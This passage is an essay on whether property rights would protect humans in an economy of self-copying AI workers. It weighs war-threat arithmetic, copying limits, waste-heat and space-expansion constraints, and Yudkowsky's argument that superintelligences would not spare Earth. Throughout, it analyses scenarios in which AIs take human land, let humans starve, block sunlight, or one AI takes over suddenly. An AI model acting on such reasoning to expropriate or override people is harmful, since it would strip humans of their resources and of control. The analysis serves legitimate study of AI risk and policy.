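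Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their proposal gives humans no safety once they have nothing to offer. They hope this point is far off, because an AI that is better than humans at everything may still hire humans if its own time is worth more elsewhere. Whether it would depends on which resource is scarce. If AIs are short of chips, they can save chips by hiring human technicians and paying them in food and energy. If AIs are short of energy, they would do better to "let humans starve in the dark" than to use energy on feeding technicians.

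Land and energy are the resources that run short at the Malthusian limit, and human owners would still have land to rent out. But their land doesn't give AIs the same reason to keep the peace that a skill would, because AIs would lose a skilled technician's work if they killed her but could drive out a landlord and keep the land.

### What a war would protect

AIs might also respect human property because fighting would destroy resources. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which a war would destroy a fifth of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side would get 40 per cent on average, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than that.

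The threat of war protects much less human wealth when the odds are less balanced. If AIs have a 95 per cent chance of winning and the war destroys a tenth of everything, they can expect 85.5 per cent of the original total from fighting. Humans could then safely keep no more than 14.5 per cent. Land on the hypothetical island earns a third of output, so the threat of war would protect less than half of human rents.

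Salib and Goldstein suggest that humans could make an attack more damaging to AIs by preparing to cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. Humans can live without those chips more easily than AIs can. A threat like this could protect humans even if they had nothing to sell, as long as AIs couldn't disable it first.

Humans might lose a large part of their property in a settlement and still live well. Assadi describes Thomas Jefferson's policy towards Native Americans this way. Jefferson wanted the tribes to give up hunting for modern farming, which needs far less land, and then to part with most of their remaining land. Assadi told Filan that he imagined a partly forced sale, after which the tribes might need only a tenth of their land. An islander who kept a tenth of her rent would still have $4,000 a day. However, the Cherokees took up modern farming and still lost their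 land.

### Many AIs, slow change and early savings

Assadi admits that his argument fails if one AI quickly becomes more powerful than everyone else put together, because a single owner doesn't need rules about who owns what. He put the chance of a sudden takeoff driven by software alone at 5 to 10 per cent. He expects a long period in which AIs are better than people at some jobs and worse at others, so the two must work together and AIs come to depend on human law. In January 2026 he noted that the best models still had trouble booking flights. By August, AI agents were already putting in more workdays than people in OpenAI's research organisation, which makes a long period of working together look less likely.

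In the interview with Filan, Assadi put the overall risk of a disaster such as human extinction at roughly 5 to 10 per cent if AIs get property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. These are personal guesses, and they leave out milder disasters. He does expect some future wars and revolutions in which some people lose their property.

Assadi supports the case for gradual change with the history of conquest. The British let some Indian royal houses keep their estates, and some descendants of the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles. The closest case he finds to rational total expropriation is Tasmania, where British settlers killed much of the native population and sent the survivors to a penal colony. The two sides had never shared a legal system. He concludes that humans are in most danger if a powerful and clearly separate society of AIs appears suddenly, and much safer if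 many kinds of AI grow up inside mixed organisations.

Today's AI agents work alongside humans in organisations, but the agents' owners keep the proceeds, so sharing institutions with humans does not by itself give the agents a stake in the law.

AI workers could acquire a reason to uphold human property if they gained rights while their work still paid enough for them to save. Humans would then lose some land to AI buyers, but those buyers would have a good reason to defend property. If humans wait to grant rights until wages have fallen to subsistence, AI workers will have no reason to care who owns the land.

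A limit on copying would give AI workers more reason to uphold human property, because it would keep wages above subsistence and let ordinary workers save. Salib and Goldstein also oppose giving AIs an unrestricted right to copy themselves, because a huge population of cooperating copies could upset the balance their model relies on. If the island stopped at 1 million AI workers instead of 8 million, each would earn $20 a day and could save half of it. With fewer workers competing for land, each islander would collect $10,000 a day in rent instead of $40,000, giving up three quarters of their income in exchange for AI workers having something to lose.

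## Whether space expansion would relieve the pressure on Earth

A limit on copying would keep land and energy from running short. Finding more of both might do the same, and nearly all the energy within reach is in space. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) gives the Sun's output as 3.8 × 10^26 watts. The Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of that. Humanity uses about 2 × 10^13 watts, so an economy that captured all of the Sun's output would have roughly 19 trillion times as much energy as people use now.

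If AI workers spread through the solar system, they would give up almost nothing by leaving the Earth alone. But a population that keeps doubling quickly uses up even enormous resources, so the Malthusian limit may still be close enough to worry about.

### How long the extra room would last

An economy that already used all the sunlight reaching the Earth could double its energy use only 31 times before it used the Sun's entire output. That would take about 930 years at one doubling every 30 years, 31 years at one doubling a year, and two years and seven months at Hanson's rate of one doubling a month.

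According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth*, if energy use kept growing at 2.3 per cent a year from today's level, people would need the Sun's whole output within 1,350 years and the output of every star in the galaxy within 2,500. They could not reach most of those stars in that time, because the galaxy is 100,000 light years across.

Nothing travels faster than light, so the region that settlers can reach is at most a sphere whose radius grows by one light year each year. Its volume grows with the cube of time, which means that its growth rate keeps falling:

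yearly growth rate of volume = 3 / (years since departure)

Even if ships travel at the speed of light, the territory they can reach grows by 3 per cent a year after 100 years, 1 per cent after 300 and 0.3 per cent after 1,000. A population that grows by 1 per cent a year therefore grows faster than its territory after 300 years. A population that doubles every year does so after about four years, roughly when the first ship could reach the nearest star.

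Even slow population growth would eventually exceed the energy available in space, though later than fast growth would. Barnett has pointed out that growth of 1 per cent a year for 10,000 years multiplies a population by more than 10^43. If today's population of 8 billion grew at that rate for that long and shared the power of all 5 × 10^22 stars in the visible universe, each as bright as the Sun, each person would get about a seven-thousandth of a watt. A human body runs on about 100 watts.

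Expanding into space would postpone the Malthusian limit but not remove it. More territory would eventually support more workers at the same subsistence wage, as more farmland did in Malthus's model.

### Why the Earth would fill up first

Fast minds would have good reasons to stay close together. Hanson noted in 1994 that communication delays would make the Earth feel bigger to them, and that colonising space would seem slower and more forbidding. To a mind running at a thousand times human speed, a message to the Moon and back would seem to take 43 minutes. A round trip would seem to take about 12 days on average for a solar power station near Mercury, and 8,500 years for the nearest star.

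AI populations would not need much floor space on Earth. Hanson imagined uploads with bodies 7 millimetres tall that think roughly 260 times as fast as people and use 16 watts each. Billions of them could live in one high-rise building if it had enough power and cooling. A billion would use 16 gigawatts, about as much as 16 large nuclear reactors produce.

Cooling also limits how much computing the planet as a whole can support, because nearly all the energy a computer uses ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, estimate that if energy use keeps growing by around 1 per cent a year, an Earth-like planet may become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years, whether the energy comes from a star or from the planet's own fuels.

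Serious warming would start much earlier. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight. Adding 1 per cent to that with nuclear power, or with energy beamed from space, would warm the planet by about 0.6°C directly, and probably by two or three times as much once the warmer air held more water vapour. That 1 per cent is 60 times the power humanity uses now, a level we would reach after about six doublings. Solar panels on the ground add less heat, because most of the sunlight they absorb would have warmed the ground anyway, but they take up land.

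How many AI workers fit on Earth depends heavily on how much power their hardware uses. If each of the 8 trillion in the voting example ran on 16 watts, together they would need about six times humanity's present energy use, and the warming would be slight. If each used a kilowatt, about as much as a high-end AI chip uses today, they could add nearly 7 per cent to the heat the Earth absorbs. That would warm it by about 4°C, before counting the further warming from extra water vapour. Chips work well at temperatures that would kill crops and people, so AI workers might accept a climate that humans could not survive. Human landowners could then still own their land but be unable to use it.

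### How soon industry could move into space

Companies are already testing computers in orbit. On 1 October 2026, Google launched a satellite carrying four of its AI chips (Rojas, 2026, *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*). In November, it signed a deal with the rocket company Blue Origin to launch satellite data centres (Bonk, 2026, *Google signs deal with Blue Origin to send satellite data centers*).

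The attraction of putting data centres in orbit is steady sunlight. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) estimates that a solar panel in a suitable orbit produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on Earth. But launching a kilogram costs around $1,500, and that price would have to fall to about $100 for orbital data centres to match the cost of those on the ground. SpaceX might reach that price if it can fly each of its Starship rockets about ten times. Cooling looks manageable, but nobody can replace a broken chip in orbit, so a data centre there might lose 38 per cent of its computing power in five years.

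Forethought's slow scenario has about 4 gigawatts of computing going into orbit in 2031, and its fast one has up to 100 gigawatts there by the end of 2030. The consultancy BCG doubts that orbital data centres will become competitive. It thinks they could be technically feasible at scale in five to ten years but would cost 2.5 to 3 times as much as ordinary ones today. Even 100 gigawatts is only about half a per cent of humanity's energy use, so these projects might help companies waiting for a grid connection but would do little about a shortage of land or energy on Earth.

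Forethought's scenarios leave out the possibility that AI transforms the economy. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses government tables of what each industry buys from the others to calculate how fast fully automated factories could reproduce themselves. According to a summary by Forethought, they could double about once a year, even with heavy regulation.

If energy use on Earth doubled every year, it could reach the level that adds 1 per cent to the planet's heat in about six years. A space industry that started at 100 gigawatts and grew at the same rate would need between 13 and 14 years to reach that level. For most of a decade, or several thousand years of a fast AI's experience, space would do little to relieve the pressure on Earth. Land rents would be very high during that time, and AI workers would have the most to gain by taking the land.

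After that, energy from space could grow enormously. Armstrong and Sandberg describe how machines might turn the planet Mercury into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun in 31 years. The machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. They use a tenth of the power to launch rock and metal into space, where factories take five years to make it into more collectors. The new collectors beam power back to Mercury, so the machines dig faster, and they dismantle most of the planet in the last four years.

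*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* calls this kind of engineering fun but easy to criticise. One problem is heat. Lifting most of Mercury against its own gravity in four years takes about 10^22 watts. If waste heat equal to a hundredth of that stayed on the surface, the ground would reach about 2,100°C, hot enough to melt iron. Keeping it below about 700°C would extend the work from four years to more than a century, during which an economy that doubles every year would double more than 100 times.

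### How expansion changes rents

Landowners on Earth might expect new territory to make their land less valuable. On the hypothetical island, 8 million machine workers earn $10 a day each and an acre rents for $40,000 a day. Suppose a second island of the same size opens up nearby, and half the workers move there. With more land per worker, wages rise to $12.60 a day and the rent on an acre falls to about $25,200.

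But a worker still costs only $10 a day to run, so copying starts again. It stops when there are 8 million workers on each island, wages are back at $10 and an acre rents for $40,000 again. The owners of the first island end up with the same income as before but only half of all the rent. New territory lowers rents only while expansion stays ahead of copying, which is unlikely to last long because copying can be fast and space is slow to develop.

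If the owners of the first island also own the second, their income doubles. The rest of the solar system receives about two billion times as much sunlight as Earth, so it matters a great deal who owns that territory.

### Who could own space

At present, hardly anyone could collect rent in space. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids countries to claim space, the Moon or other planets as territory. Most lawyers conclude that private parties cannot own land there either, because no government could grant them title. Owners keep whatever they launch or build, and a 2015 US law also lets citizens keep what they mine from asteroids. Someone can therefore own a solar collector and the iron in it, but not the sunlight that falls on it or the orbit it occupies.

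Because resources in space have no owners yet, the gains would go to whoever arrived first and could stay. If companies owned the machines, their shareholders would benefit. If self-owning AIs built the collectors, humans might get nothing, even though nobody had taken their property.

A few humans could also take nearly all the resources in space. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) suggests that a country could come to dominate the world economy by seizing unclaimed resources there. The main uncertainty is whether a small lead would be enough, for example whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could seize more than 90 per cent of the solar system. For everyone else on Earth, that might be little better than losing those resources to AIs.

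A new treaty could give people a claim to space resources before anyone depends on them. If it divided the Sun's output equally, each of the 8 billion people alive today would own almost 5 × 10^16 watts, more than 2,000 times what all of humanity uses now. Anyone who collected the energy would owe them rent. Courts would still have to make the collectors pay, which would get harder the farther they were from Earth.

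### Competition at the frontier

Beyond the solar system, property law might not work at all. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Hanson models colonists who send small ships, or seeds, from star to star. He assumes that each star belongs to whoever lands first, because it is hard to enforce a claim against ships traveling at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Over many generations, the fastest-moving lineages come to dominate the frontier.

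The number of new colonies that each colony founds depends on three things:

new colonies = (resources ÷ cost of one seed) ÷ (seeds launched per survivor)

Hanson shows that at the leading edge of space colonization, the number of new colonies each colony founds settles at one. A colony might build a million seeds, of which only one survives the journey. If two usually survived, colonists could leave a little earlier or fly farther and still found one new colony, and lineages that did so would pull ahead of the rest. The frontier therefore has its own Malthusian limit, at which colonists spend everything they have on staying in front.

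Hanson also found cases in which such colonists should not leave home until growth there slows. While an economy doubles every year, settlers who wait a year can launch twice as many seeds. Interstellar travel would therefore probably come too late to prevent crowding in the solar system.

This kind of selection needs many generations of colonies. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that two or three stages could reach every accessible star, because probes could fly directly to distant galaxies. If each probe carried a 30-gram self-replicating machine, launching them all would take no more than six hours of the Sun's energy. *Space races* points out that with so few generations, competition might lead to different strategies from those Hanson predicts. Hanson (2008) thinks the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

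People on Earth could not expect much income from the frontier in either case, because a lender cannot repossess a ship that has left at half the speed of light. Hanson's model is mildly reassuring about their safety, though, because in it the most aggressive lineages head outwards and any stragglers hurry to catch up. But the Sun would be a tempting resource. *On Eating the Sun* notes that it contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years, and that a civilisation could eventually use that mass to build and run computers.

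### Whether anyone would spare the Earth

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), disputes the view of some AI optimists that the Earth will be safe because the solar system is so large. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), he compares the Earth's share of sunlight to $77 of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune. Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger $77, but that is no reason to expect him to do it.

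Nor does Yudkowsky expect humans to buy the sunlight with their work, since AIs could probably produce more with it themselves.

Others hope that AIs will be too easygoing to want all the sunlight. Yudkowsky answers that easygoing AIs are not the most profitable, so companies will keep building more ambitious ones. He adds that the size of the solar system would hardly matter if AIs did care about people. Human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts in total, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

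Yudkowsky is right that people don't give something away just because it is easy to spare. But humans already own the Earth, so AIs would have to take it rather than decline to give it. Arnault would not risk prison to steal $77 from a stranger, even though he would not give a stranger that much. In the scenario with 8 trillion AIs, taking all the human land would bring each AI $5 a day. If the AI population grew in proportion to the sunlight it could use, the same land would bring each AI about two billionths of a dollar a day. Even a very small risk of punishment, or a faint liking for humans, would outweigh that.

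This protects humans only if AIs care somewhat about people or have someone to fear, and it protects them less against a single clan that could keep the whole Earth for itself.

AIs might also harm landowners without touching their land, by blocking sunlight, which nobody owns on its way to Earth. Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm would orbit at about Mercury's distance, between the Earth and the Sun, and would cut off sunlight to every farm unless its builders deliberately left a gap.

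A commenter on *On Eating the Sun* expects that if humans keep even a vaguely democratic system, most of them will want to go on living on Earth in their own bodies and will probably refuse to let anyone dismantle the Sun. That depends on humans still having a say when the decision comes. Earth would become a tiny part of the economy only after the move into space. Until then, AI workers would be crowded together on Earth and human-owned land would still be a large share of all wealth, so the size of the solar system would give people very little protection.
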